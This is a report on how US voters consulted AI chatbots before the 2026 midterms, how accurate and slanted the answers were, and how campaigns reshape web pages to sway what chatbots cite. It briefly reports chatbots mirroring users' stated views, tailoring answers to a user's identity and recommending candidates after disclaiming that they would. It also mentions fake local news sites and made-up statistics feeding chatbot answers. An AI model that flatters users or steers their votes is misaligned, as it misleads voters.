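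The consultants' poll comes closer to measuring it. About four in ten likely voters had received election information from an AI search summary, twice the share who had ever deliberately used an AI tool to find it. Only 53% of those who had received a summary knew that AI wrote it, so nearly a fifth of likely voters had read AI-written election information without realizing it. This supports Anchor Change's argument that many voters will think they Googled something.

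These figures depend on people remembering a few lines at the top of a page, and they include people who wanted to know when the polls close as well as people comparing candidates. But Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults see AI summaries at least sometimes in searches on any subject. Campaigns can use more familiar methods to reach this larger audience, since Google says that ordinary SEO still works for its summaries.

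### Counting prompts instead of people

Evertune, a company that sells GEO to brands, counted the prompts people typed. Its *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports that users sent about 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats in August 2026, and about 40,000 a week about the midterms specifically. The numbers come from EverPanel, the company's collection of more than 150 million real conversations with chatbots.

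A record of actual conversations avoids the problem of people misremembering or overstating their plans. But in its account, Evertune doesn't explain how it obtained the conversations, what period they cover, or whether the weekly figures are counts within the panel or estimates for the whole country. If it collects them through browser software, as some such panels do, it would miss conversations in phone apps.

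The midterm figure is far too low to be a national total if Pew is even roughly right. If each of Pew's 21 million people sent just one question between the start of August and mid-October, the average would be almost two million a week, nearly fifty times Evertune's count. August is early, and most people presumably asked later, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. The way Evertune sorts prompts by topic may explain more of it. A resident who asks who would be best on housing in Harlow Bend mentions neither a party nor the midterms, so Evertune could easily leave the question out of both counts, even though it is the question Kellan's campaign cares about.

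The larger figure has the opposite weakness, because a prompt about Republicans or Democrats might come from a student writing an essay or someone arguing about the news. It also counts prompts rather than people, and one voter could send dozens in a single session. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, told NPR he spent hours going through every race on his ballot with ChatGPT.

Evertune's estimate of how users divide between chatbots is probably more reliable than its totals because it doesn't require scaling up from the panel, though it would be inaccurate if the panel has too many ChatGPT users. Between 70% and 85% of the people asking about the parties or the midterms used ChatGPT. Gemini came second, and Copilot and Perplexity together had a tiny share. A campaign that can check only one chatbot should check ChatGPT.

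## What do chatbots say when a voter asks whom to support?

Most chatbots won't name a candidate when a voter just asks "who should I vote for?", but they often will once the voter has explained what matters to them. In July 2026, Evertune put election questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews, and found that none of them would endorse anyone. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, which also tests chatbots, told WTOP that they are "surprisingly willing" to recommend and rank candidates. Whether the voter has explained their priorities accounts for most of this apparent conflict.

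### How the wording changes the answer

Evertune ran 63,000 prompts across six products, but many were repeats. The company says it puts each prompt to each model 100 times, and at that rate there would be only 105 different questions. The questions covered the top issues and the two parties' positions on them, both nationally and in Georgia's Senate race between Jon Ossoff and Mike Collins. Evertune doesn't report how many were requests for a recommendation, or which model versions answered. It did not test Claude or Grok.

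The finding is limited but believable, partly because a company that sells GEO gains little from showing that chatbots are cautious. However, voters may be able to get around the refusals. After saying "I can't tell you who you should vote for", ChatGPT offered a neutral comparison that voters could weigh against their own priorities. A voter who accepts that offer and lists some priorities is close to asking for a recommendation.

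Several voters asked chatbots for help choosing candidates in the 2026 primaries, according to a July New York Times story that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Who should I vote for?* Chris Johnson, a Republican in Atlanta with libertarian views, asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. It resisted until he told it to go by voting history, then suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, gave Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude declined. When she then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, Claude advised her to vote for Mayor Karen Bass over City Council member Nithya Raman. The story doesn't give the model versions.

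Taylor got a recommendation when she stated her politics, but not from the photograph alone. Uploading a ballot mainly saves the voter from typing out every race. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in Corona, California, faced 61 candidates for governor, so he uploaded his ballot and asked Claude which of them best matched his values. He finished the whole ballot in under half an hour.

Grok may recommend candidates with less prompting. In November 2025 the conservative outlet PJ Media (2025) reported that Grok had recommended a straight Democratic ticket to someone who gave it a sample Virginia ballot and asked how to fill it in. The evidence was a screenshot from X and the writer's trial with part of a California ballot, so it shows Grok could do this at the time, but not how often it did.

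Chatbots can name candidates in response to a question about one issue, without any back-and-forth. Claude named Gavin Newsom when NOTUS asked about affordability, and chatbots ranked Tom Steyer by issue in Run for Something's case study. Haines's remark combines recommending, ranking and comparing candidates by issue, and WTOP gives no separate figures for each. CampSight's users are also likely to ask about obscure primaries and school boards, which Evertune's questions did not cover.

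Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, observed that ChatGPT and Claude often say they can't give voting advice and then suggest a candidate or party anyway. A researcher who looked only for the disclaimer would record such an answer as a refusal, even if a consultant counting names would record it as a success.

If these cases are typical, a resident of Harlow Bend who asks a chatbot "Who should I vote for?" will probably get a polite refusal and a comparison of Ruth Kellan and Dale Purvis. If the resident asks who is best on housing, the comparison might lean toward one of them. If asked to rank the candidates by how many homes each would allow, the chatbot might do so. If the resident writes "I rent, I can't afford another increase, and here is my ballot", it will quite likely name a candidate to vote for.

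### What the companies tell their models

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's statement on the 2026 elections forbids the company's model from telling voters which candidate fits their views. Anthropic's April statement, *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), calls for answers that help people reach their own conclusions "rather than steer them toward a particular viewpoint". In an earlier post, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says Claude should avoid "unsolicited political opinions", use neutral terms, and represent several perspectives where people disagree about facts or morals. In training, Anthropic rewards answers that don't identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow these standards.

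In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, updated 20 October), OpenAI promises to keep ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". This principle comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the 2025 version's user-level rules, which users can set aside. OpenAI also says ChatGPT should not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge people in a particular direction.

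Google has published less on this point. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found no discussion of political bias in Google's elections statement. In a quick test in June, ordinary Google searches about elections still produced no AI answer, but Gemini and AI Mode responded. Google probably did show AI summaries on some election topics, since many likely voters in the consultants' poll had received election information from one.

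xAI, the company behind Grok, had no clear election policy in June, and Bernard cites a San Francisco Standard report that Grok would happily endorse candidates. Elon Musk has advertised Grok's bluntness. Fox News describes a post Musk shared in which several chatbots had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether Donald Trump is racist. Grok answered "No", while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would not give a one-word answer.

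A chatbot can rank candidates by issue within Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules because the voter supplies the values. To endorse a candidate outright, the chatbot would have to rank the issues itself, such as by putting housing above schools. When the voter has already ranked them, the chatbot can treat the rest as matching candidates to those priorities. The opinion is then no longer unsolicited, and the user is in control.

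The companies also have a reason to discourage refusals. Bernard points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both count refusing to discuss political topics as a fault in their bias tests. Claude used to be stricter. When The Free Press asked five chatbots 16 questions about the 2024 presidential race, Claude refused to answer them from Trump's perspective and then refused any further questions about which candidate it preferred. By the 2026 primaries, it was advising Taylor on how to stop a Republican from becoming mayor.

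Matching still requires judgment. Suppose Kellan voted to allow apartments near the station, and Purvis wants to lower building fees. Which of them is "best on housing" depends on whether the measure is rents next year, homes built in ten years or something else, and a chatbot may choose a measure without saying so. Its answer also depends on what information it can find. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The New York Times that current tools probably favor candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. If Kellan has published a detailed plan and Purvis has only a slogan, a chatbot could favor Kellan even when advising a resident who would prefer what Purvis intends to do.

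A rule against endorsements hinders campaigns less than it seems to, because chatbots can still answer questions about issues. Visigent's plan for Mike Minogue targeted those answers.

### Factual errors

A recommendation can be bad because its facts are wrong. The most careful recent test of accuracy covers how to vote rather than whom to vote for. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research organization. They wrote 15 ordinary questions and five leading ones for each of ten states, and asked each model all of them in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. The ordinary questions covered subjects such as registration and mail ballots, and analysts compared each answer to them with one they had compiled from official sources.

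In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were complete and accurate. Most of the others left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline, but 12% of all the answers were outdated or wrong. Meta's model, Muse Spark, twice gave the election date as November 4 instead of November 3. In Spanish, only 55% of the answers were complete and accurate.

The models did much better on the leading questions, such as one that asked how many noncitizens vote in Ohio "without getting caught". *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that they rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of the English answers and supported it in about 1%. A chatbot is therefore unlikely to confirm a false rumor about election fraud that a voter brings to it, at least in its first reply.

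For *Introducing NewsBench*, Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, gave four chatbots 3,136 prompts about politics, the economy, foreign affairs and other news in the months before May 2026. About 30% of the 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error. In one, Claude attributed two quotes from Adelita Grijalva to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. Errors appeared in nearly 36% of all answers about elections and almost 52% of Grok's, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

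The table combines results from the two tests. The model names and the middle two columns are from the June test of voting questions, and the last column is from Forum AI's test across all subjects. Forum AI mentioned GPT-5.5 in its announcement but didn't give the other models' versions.

| Chatbot | Model in June 2026 | Complete and accurate, English | Drop in Spanish | News answers with a factual error |
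|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points | 9% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 points | 25% |
| Grok | Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points | 43% |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points | 41% |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 points | Not tested |
| Meta AI | Muse Spark | 61% | More than 20 points | Not tested |

The two tests used quite different questions and grading methods, yet both put ChatGPT first and Gemini second, with Claude and Grok well behind and close together. That agreement is more persuasive than any single percentage. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once, chose states where the rules had changed or were in dispute, and reached five of the models through programming interfaces instead of the apps voters use. They collected Meta's answers by hand, so those are not directly comparable. The results may also have become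 outdated quickly, since by September Anthropic was publishing instructions for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1.

Forum AI's most quoted figure, that 90% of answers about elections were flawed, counts any answer that failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Since 36% contained an error, at least 54% failed only on bias or sources, which are more a matter of judgment. Forum AI graded the answers with AI judges that it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. If the judges' mistakes were spread evenly across the three criteria and were independent of one another, the judges would wrongly fault about a third of perfect answers. Forum AI has an interest in the result, because a poor score strengthens its case that AI companies need outside evaluators. Anthropic told reporters it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

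Chatbots did better in other research. In February, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC stories. The best scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions. The same researchers had found that chatbots answer news questions much worse with search turned off.

Both sets of results can be right, because a multiple-choice question tests one fact and an ordinary answer may contain dozens. A comparison of two candidates on five issues, for example, might contain 20 facts. If a chatbot gets each fact right 98% of the time, about a third of such answers will contain a mistake. Some of the mistakes will be trivial, but one could be about a candidate's past vote on the issue that decides whom the voter supports.

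### Political slant

An answer can be accurate and still favor one side. Almost a quarter of the answers in Forum AI's test failed its neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. On election prompts, all of Claude's one-sided answers leaned left, as did 92% of ChatGPT's and 90% of Gemini's, while 76% of Grok's leaned right. These figures don't measure how often each chatbot gave one-sided answers, so Claude's result on election prompts could reflect only a few failures.

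Anthropic's own tests gave much better results. In April it scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.6 at 96%. Its method pairs requests from opposite sides, such as essays defending Democratic and Republican health policy, and checks whether the model puts equal effort into both. When Anthropic described the method in November 2025, it reported results from 1,350 pairs: Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94% and GPT-5 89%. Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader in that round, though GPT-5 agreed with its judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time.

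A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still favor one side when asked a plain question, so a high score from Anthropic doesn't contradict Forum AI's result. Plain questions are closer to what voters ask. According to Digital Trends, a 2026 Washington Post test of such questions found that OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time, while Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. The Post used short answers on contentious issues, and short answers leave less room for qualifications.

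A chatbot's general political slant doesn't reliably predict which candidate it will recommend. Grok leaned right in Forum AI's test, yet a few months earlier it had told people to vote for Democrats in Virginia. The model may have changed in between, or its slant on issues may not carry over to the candidates it recommends.

In February and March 2026, a Danish team asked models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families which party each of a set of fictitious voters should choose. The team built these voters from real candidates' answers to a political questionnaire, according to *Researchers*, the University of Copenhagen's summary of the study. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats any voter's first choice, though all three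 are established parties.

The Danish team gave the models no background information beyond what they had learned in training, so a chatbot with web search might do better. But the same kind of failure has appeared elsewhere. Erikson recounts that before the Dutch election of October 2025, the national data protection authority warned voters against chatbots' advice because the chatbots greatly over-recommended two of the 15 parties. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* describes models telling left-wing voters in Japan to vote for the communist party. In all three countries, the chatbots failed to distinguish between parties with some views in common.

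This is less of a danger in an American general election, where most voters can tell a Democrat from a Republican without help. A primary with 61 candidates or a local race without party labels is much more like the Danish test. In a follow-up study, the Dutch authority found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones, presumably because they had less information about the local parties, which is also Purvis's problem.

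### Different answers for different voters

Chatbots should give different recommendations to voters with different priorities, but they shouldn't change their account of the facts to suit the person asking, or guess people's views from who they are. If Kellan voted for more apartments, a renter and a homeowner may reasonably judge that vote differently, but the chatbot should tell both of them about it.

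Forum AI gave the chatbots two opposing statements, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever one it received. Grok took the right-wing position both times, while Claude and Gemini engaged with both statements without endorsing either. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI and political persuasion, told The New York Times that AI tends to mirror users' biases and present candidates from the voter's point of view. Rand had nevertheless used AI to choose candidates for a local school board by uploading an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asking who best matched his values.

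A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is trying to measure this variation for the 2026 midterms. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy because they were still working out how to analyze the data rigorously. But Adam Berinsky, one of the leaders, said voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

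The firmest figures from MIT cover the 2024 election and models that have since been replaced. From July to November of that year, researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 questions almost daily and collected more than 16 million answers. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the answers shifted, to varying degrees, when the user added a line such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". The second line states no political opinion, so any change in a political answer would have rested on an assumption about Hispanic voters. Sarah Cen, the study's lead author, suggested that chatbots should start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation bring out what the user wants.

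No one knows whether current models still react to such lines, and testing this properly would take more than single questions. De la Fuente's team and Anthropic's bias test both scored replies to single prompts, with no earlier conversation. Taylor and Johnson got candidates' names only after pressing further. A campaign worker who types one question into a new chat will see a reply more like the ones the researchers saw than the ones these voters got.

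## What do campaigns change on the web, and why might it work?

Campaigns usually begin by asking chatbots the questions voters might ask and saving each answer and the pages it cites. They then rewrite their own websites, fill in their entries on reference sites such as Ballotpedia, seek news coverage, post on YouTube or Reddit, and ask the questions again. Most of the advice on this comes from people who sell or promote such services, and independent research contradicts some of it.

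### Asking the chatbots first

CampSight automates this step. In its June launch announcement, Run for Something (2026) said the software had already tracked and analyzed more than 300,000 chatbot conversations. CampSight compares how candidates describe themselves with how chatbots describe them, lists the sources the chatbots used, and flags possible misinformation. A small campaign could do a rough version of the same work with a spreadsheet.

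*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, describes a test of 112 startups. ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of their products when the question named them, but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers when it didn't. Ruth Kellan's staff would therefore learn little from asking a chatbot "What is Ruth Kellan's housing plan?" and more from asking "Who is running for mayor of Harlow Bend?" or "Who would do the most about rents?"

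Chatbots sometimes fail to list all the candidates in a race. *AI and Elections*, from the nonprofit States United, reports that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists for 89% of questions about who was running for governor, though Arizona's large and changing field accounted for most of the gaps. The study covered nearly 1,000 answers about six states, from fall 2025 and the following winter. Chatbots did better in California's primary for governor. In *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), speakers from Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology for the left, reported that the leading models listed the full field well. But when the models relied on training data instead of searching, some answers discussed a prominent candidate's 2020 presidential run without mentioning that he was now running for governor.

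An audit is more useful if it shows why a page is missing from the answers. Martinez calculates the chance that a chatbot cites a page by multiplying three others: the chance that it searches, the chance that the search returns the page, and the chance that it cites the page once it has it. Suppose a chatbot runs a search for 80% of questions about housing in Harlow Bend, finds Kellan's page in 25% of those searches, and cites the page 20% of the times it finds it. It will then cite the page in 4% of all its answers about housing there (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2). If a rewrite of the page raised the 20% to 40% but cut the 25% to 12.5%, the result would still be 4%.

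Rewrites can have this kind of side effect. In SAGEO Arena, a test Martinez describes that used 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries, rewriting only the body text of pages to attract citations cut their presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%. Many earlier experiments did not detect this because they gave the model a fixed set of pages without testing whether a search would find them.

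The apps voters use show the pages a chatbot cites, but OpenAI's programming interface also lists the pages the chatbot retrieved. Without that list, a consultant can't tell whether ChatGPT failed to find Kellan's page or found it and cited another.

### The campaign's own website

The best-known comparison of campaign websites comes from the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey. Mike Gehrke, a Democratic researcher at the consulting firm GPS Impact, describes it in Campaigns and Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*. His firm scored websites on six criteria, including how easily AI systems could find them and how clearly they were written. Republican Jack Ciattarelli's site scored 74, among the highest in the review. It had clear navigation and labeled sections on affordability, education and energy. Democrat Mikie Sherrill's site scored 66. It was harder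 for AI systems to index because it relied heavily on JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser, and kept policy material in PDFs.

But when the firm asked Google's AI "What will Jack Ciattarelli do on healthcare?", the answer cited none of his pages. It drew on older sources, including the New Jersey AFL-CIO and Planned Parenthood, which had both endorsed Sherrill. In Google's answers about Sherrill, about half of the citations were to pages she controlled. Her official congressional website and her YouTube videos had recent statements organized by issue, and Google's AI found the official site before her campaign site.

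Gehrke blames Ciattarelli's trouble on missing structured data, a lack of clear questions and answers, and too few fresh updates. He adds that the material existed but was buried too deep. This last explanation is the most convincing, because healthcare isn't among the labeled sections he mentions, and a voter's question about healthcare would match a healthcare page much better than an affordability page. The result also casts doubt on the scores, because the site with the higher score did worse. Gehrke gives only one question for Ciattarelli and doesn't report how often the firm repeated it.

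Independent evidence supports the emphasis on matching the question more than the emphasis on formatting. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website, which removes the advantage of belonging to a popular one. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ) received 18% more citations than pages without one, but popular websites also use FAQ blocks more. Within a website, pages with an FAQ block received 3% fewer citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Similarly, pages with structured data received 7.5% more citations across websites and 5% fewer within them.

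*AI Answer Engine Citation Behavior An Empirical Analysis of the GEO16 Framework* (2025) called structured page features a key determinant of whether a chatbot cites a page. But if well-known websites have both better code and more citations, the code will appear to work even when it does nothing, which may help explain the finding. Adding structured data to a campaign site is cheap and probably harmless, but a candidate shouldn't pay a consultant much for it.

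Among pages on the same website, those whose best paragraph matched people's questions better by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average page and one in the top sixth, received 15.5% more citations. Pages with better-matching titles received 14% more. These associations were smaller and less reliable for companies' own pages in the home-internet market, but among little-known software vendors, pages with better-matching titles received 34% more citations. A mayoral candidate's website is more like the vendors' sites. These findings are correlations, and most of the variation between pages was unrelated to any feature the researchers measured.

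Giving each issue its own page, with a plain title and a first paragraph that answers the question, can help ChatGPT find the page, because it ranks pages partly by how close they are in meaning to its search queries. The page doesn't need the voter's exact words, and repeating keywords was either useless or harmful in the studies Martinez reviewed. Detailed, clearly labeled issue pages also helped Jon Ossoff's campaign site in Evertune's comparison of Georgia's Senate candidates.

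A question-and-answer format probably helps, if it helps at all, because it makes a campaign write headings close to what voters would ask and put a direct answer below each one. The format has no benefit by itself.

Dustin Lloyd's changes in Missouri fit that explanation. Before he made them, chatbots gave voters only basic information about him and left out his focus on small businesses, The New York Times reports. After he published the question-and-answer page, chatbots connected his personal history with his policy goals. In a primary for the state legislature, hardly any other page would have made that connection, so one new page could change chatbots' answers a lot. CampSight found that Lloyd appeared in certain answers significantly more than his opponents did, NOTUS reported in June. He lost the August primary to Tanya Lakins by 2,380 votes to 782, according to the unofficial count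 in Clay County's *2026 Primary Election Summary* (2026).

Replacing PDFs with ordinary web pages and letting crawlers in helps search tools read a campaign's material before voters ask about it. A search can't return a page that its crawler never read. Some campaigns deliberately block crawlers with robots.txt, a file that tells them which parts of a site to avoid, and Gehrke advises against this. Others may block them by accident, as Ballotpedia did with ChatGPT. Fixing this only makes a page available to search, where it still has to compete with other pages.

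The evidence on dates is mixed. Martinez cites an experiment with 252,000 trials in which recent dates made a source more likely to be the first one cited, while formatting had little effect. In Chen and Koudas's data, older pages received slightly fewer citations, but not consistently. A recent date should help with questions about a current election.

Practitioners and researchers seem to disagree about how long web pages should be. Jordan Haines of Run for Something told WTOP that campaigns are replacing brief policy blurbs with far more detail, and Higher Ground Labs says that long, substantive content does well even when no human would finish it. Chen and Koudas found no link between a page's length and its citations within a website. Among pages that ChatGPT ranked equally, it favored the shorter ones. A campaign can reconcile the two by writing one short, detailed page per issue.

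How much this matters depends on the chatbot. In the home-internet market, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites, compared with 17% of Gemini's. For the software vendors, though, the share was about half for every chatbot.

### Rewriting one paragraph

Suppose Kellan's website has a page called "Our Vision", with this paragraph on housing:

> Ruth believes that everyone deserves a place to call home. She has always fought for common-sense housing solutions, and she will keep working to build a stronger community for all of us.

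A chatbot that retrieves this has nothing to report except that Kellan is in favor of housing. Her staff could move the subject to its own page, titled "Ruth Kellan's housing plan for Harlow Bend", and write:

> What would Ruth Kellan do about rents in Harlow Bend?
>
> As mayor of Harlow Bend, Ruth Kellan would allow four-story apartment buildings on Mill Street and require one in ten of the new apartments to rent for less than the market rate. As a council member, Ruth Kellan voted in March 2025 to allow apartments near the station (see the council minutes). Ruth Kellan's housing plan does not limit rents in existing buildings.
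>
> Updated October 5, 2026

| Change | Step it acts on | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| The title names the candidate, the subject and the town | Retrieval | Titles that match voters' questions go with more citations, especially for little-known names |
| The heading uses a voter's words | Retrieval | The page is closer in meaning to the chatbot's search queries |
| Full names replace "Ruth", "she" and "community" | Writing the answer | The passage still makes sense if the chatbot keeps only one sentence |
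| Two proposals replace "common-sense housing solutions" | Writing the answer | The chatbot has a policy to repeat, with a figure it can attribute to the page |
| The vote has a date and a link to the minutes | Writing the answer | A voter, or a chatbot that opens the minutes, can check it |
| The last sentence states a limit of the plan | Writing the answer | The chatbot is less likely to tell renters that Kellan would cap their rent |
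| The page shows when the staff last updated it | Retrieval and writing the answer | Recent dates seem to help on time-sensitive questions |

The evidence for these changes is uneven. The advice on titles and wording rests on Chen and Koudas's comparisons, but in the home-internet market a better title made no difference to ChatGPT. Martinez rates the evidence for including specific, easily extracted facts as moderate to strong, but most of it comes from tests in which the model already had the page. The reasons given for using full names and stating the plan's limit are common sense, and no experiment tested them on candidates.

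It is up to the campaign to keep its figures accurate. Martinez warns that a made-up statistic can also make a model more likely to reuse a page, so Kellan could gain as much from a false figure as from a true one, at least until someone checked it.

A political consultant might also object that the first paragraph is vague on purpose. Some residents of Mill Street won't want four-story buildings, and renters may be disappointed to read that Kellan won't cap their rents. The new version gives chatbots something to quote, but it also gives Dale Purvis material for an attack. Still, if a campaign avoids specifics, it can't expect chatbots to supply favorable ones.

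### Ballotpedia, Wikipedia and official pages

A campaign's own site helps only if a chatbot searches for the candidate. For obscure races, a page that lists every candidate may matter more. Marketplace reported that, for this reason, the Denver-area transit board candidate told his rivals, in effect, that they all needed to be on Ballotpedia so that chatbots would recognize the race.

A listing affects the first round of searching. Once a chatbot finds a page that names the race and the candidates, it can search for each candidate. The software vendors that Chen and Koudas studied likewise depended on other people's pages. But a listing only gets a candidate mentioned. It doesn't make the answer more favorable, and it helps opponents just as much. In ChatGPT, it may have had little effect until October, when Ballotpedia lifted its accidental block.

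Candidates can also put their own words on a site that chatbots already use by filling in Ballotpedia's survey. Ballotpedia's *Dustin Lloyd* shows that Lloyd completed it in 2026. Candidates often miss such opportunities. Higher Ground Labs reports that in California, chatbots constantly cited the secretary of state's page of candidate statements, yet only one of the four candidates for governor its speakers tracked had submitted a statement.

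Government pages seem to do fairly well in AI search summaries. The State of Georgia (2026) cites a Pew finding that government and academic sources make up about 6% of the sources in Google's AI Overviews, compared with 2% in ordinary results. This may partly explain why Google's AI favored Sherrill's congressional site, an advantage that a challenger who has never held office doesn't have. But chatbots don't always send voters to official sources. In States United's test, ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39% of its answers.

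Wikipedia is a more valuable target. It accounted for 12.3% of the 3,481 links in States United's study and was the main source on questions about candidates. In *Answer Bubbles* (2026), it was the most cited site in every system tested, appearing in 49% of answers from a GPT model with web search and 28% of Google's AI Overviews. Caucus AI found that a correction there can reach answers within minutes. But operatives told NOTUS that Wikipedia is harder for campaigns to edit than other sites. Volunteers can undo whatever a campaign adds, and most candidates for local office don't have an article to correct.

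Tim Chambers of Dewey Digital told Marketplace that candidates should also appear in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that AI companies draw on. Such an archive matters mainly for training models, so it is of little use to a campaign if the election takes place before the next models come out.

### News coverage

News articles can affect both what a chatbot retrieves and what it writes, since it may find a candidate's name in an article and then repeat how the article describes them. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes the study Evertune carried out for Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. In the study, chatbots cited news coverage more than anything else, but the strongest individual pages were explainers from news outlets, parties and campaigns. Its advice to campaigns is to start from a problem, as voters do, and to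 describe each issue the same way everywhere.

The main limit is that a campaign can't write the coverage itself. It can offer the Harlow Bend newspaper a clear plan and answer its voter guide, but the reporter may write about something else. If a campaign publishes nothing useful, a chatbot may use whatever else it finds. Gehrke reports that AI answers in one state cited an opponent's campaign ad as a factual source on a candidate's economic policy.

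No single outlet will reach every chatbot. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that 20% of the citations from an OpenAI search model went to news sites, compared with 7–9% for most models from Google and Perplexity. OpenAI's models and the others also cited few of the same news sites. All these models are from 2025, and newer ones may cite news differently.

### YouTube, Reddit and the practitioners' list of favorites

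Campaigns can publish their own videos on YouTube, and even old ones can be useful. Evertune found that chatbots frequently cited clips of past interviews, which campaigns have usually set aside after a day. Chatbots presumably use a video's title, description and transcript, so a clip called "Kellan on rents in Harlow Bend" should be easier to retrieve than "Ruth on Channel 6!"

Reddit is harder to use because other users can contradict a candidate or post complaints that chatbots may then repeat. CampSight nonetheless recommended that Lloyd post threads there. In Chen and Koudas's data, Reddit received 13% of Gemini's citations for home internet. ChatGPT often retrieved Reddit threads but rarely cited them. A cited source may also have little influence on the answer. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarizes an audit in which Google's AI Overviews cited social media but used it comparatively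 little in their text.

Practitioners have drawn up informal lists of the sources each chatbot tends to cite. They base these lists on monitoring chatbots' answers to political questions, which most academic studies don't do, but they rarely publish their counts. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) counted the sites that ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity cited across a range of subjects.

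| Practitioners' claim | Who makes it | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots often leave out paywalled newspapers and publishers that are suing AI companies | Amanda Litman of Run for Something; Haines agrees on paywalls | The New York Times was the 6th most cited site and The Wall Street Journal the 13th in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* |
| Chatbots cite local news more than national news | Haines | Higher Ground Labs reports that local nonprofit newsrooms carried great weight in California, but Haines was among its speakers |
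| Chatbots cite Reddit far more than Facebook | Litman | Reddit was 3rd in the same count, but AI Overviews cited Facebook for 10% of queries and Reddit for 7% in *Answer Bubbles* |
| Chatbots cite LinkedIn far more than Facebook or Instagram | Litman | Facebook was a top-cited site in California, according to Higher Ground Labs; none of these studies gives a figure for LinkedIn |
| Gemini relies more heavily on YouTube | Operatives who spoke to NOTUS | YouTube was the most cited site in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, but that ranking doesn't single out Gemini |
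| Grok relies more heavily on X | Operatives who spoke to NOTUS | None of these studies tested Grok |

The claim about paywalls has the weakest support. The New York Times is suing OpenAI and uses software to keep AI crawlers out, yet it was one of the most cited sites. Litman could still be right about elections, because the count covered other subjects and didn't measure how often each newspaper would have appeared without a paywall. Some publishers also have agreements with AI companies, as The Washington Post does with OpenAI. Kellan could ask the Harlow Bend newspaper to keep its voter guide free to read, which would help voters even if chatbots don't use it.

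Practitioners disagree about how much chatbots rely on Facebook. Speakers at the Higher Ground event, including Haines, reported that chatbots drew on public Facebook posts and even comments, while Litman told NOTUS that chatbots cited Facebook far less than Reddit. The difference may come from which chatbots they monitored. In *Answer Bubbles*, the GPT model favored encyclopedias and news agencies, while Google's AI Overviews made more use of forums and social media. A campaign would do better to check which sources chatbots cite about its own race than to follow a general list.

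Visigent's plan for Mike Minogue would have gone much further, with hundreds of pages and paid placements on other websites. Some people have used deceptive versions of these tactics. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes fake local news sites that ChatGPT picked up.

### Asking again

After making its changes, a campaign asks the chatbots the same questions again. Martinez recommends three to five wordings of each question and suggests seven or eight repeats as a starting point. With ten questions, three wordings, eight repeats and three chatbots, Kellan's staff would need 720 answers before the changes and another 720 afterwards, which is a good reason to use software.

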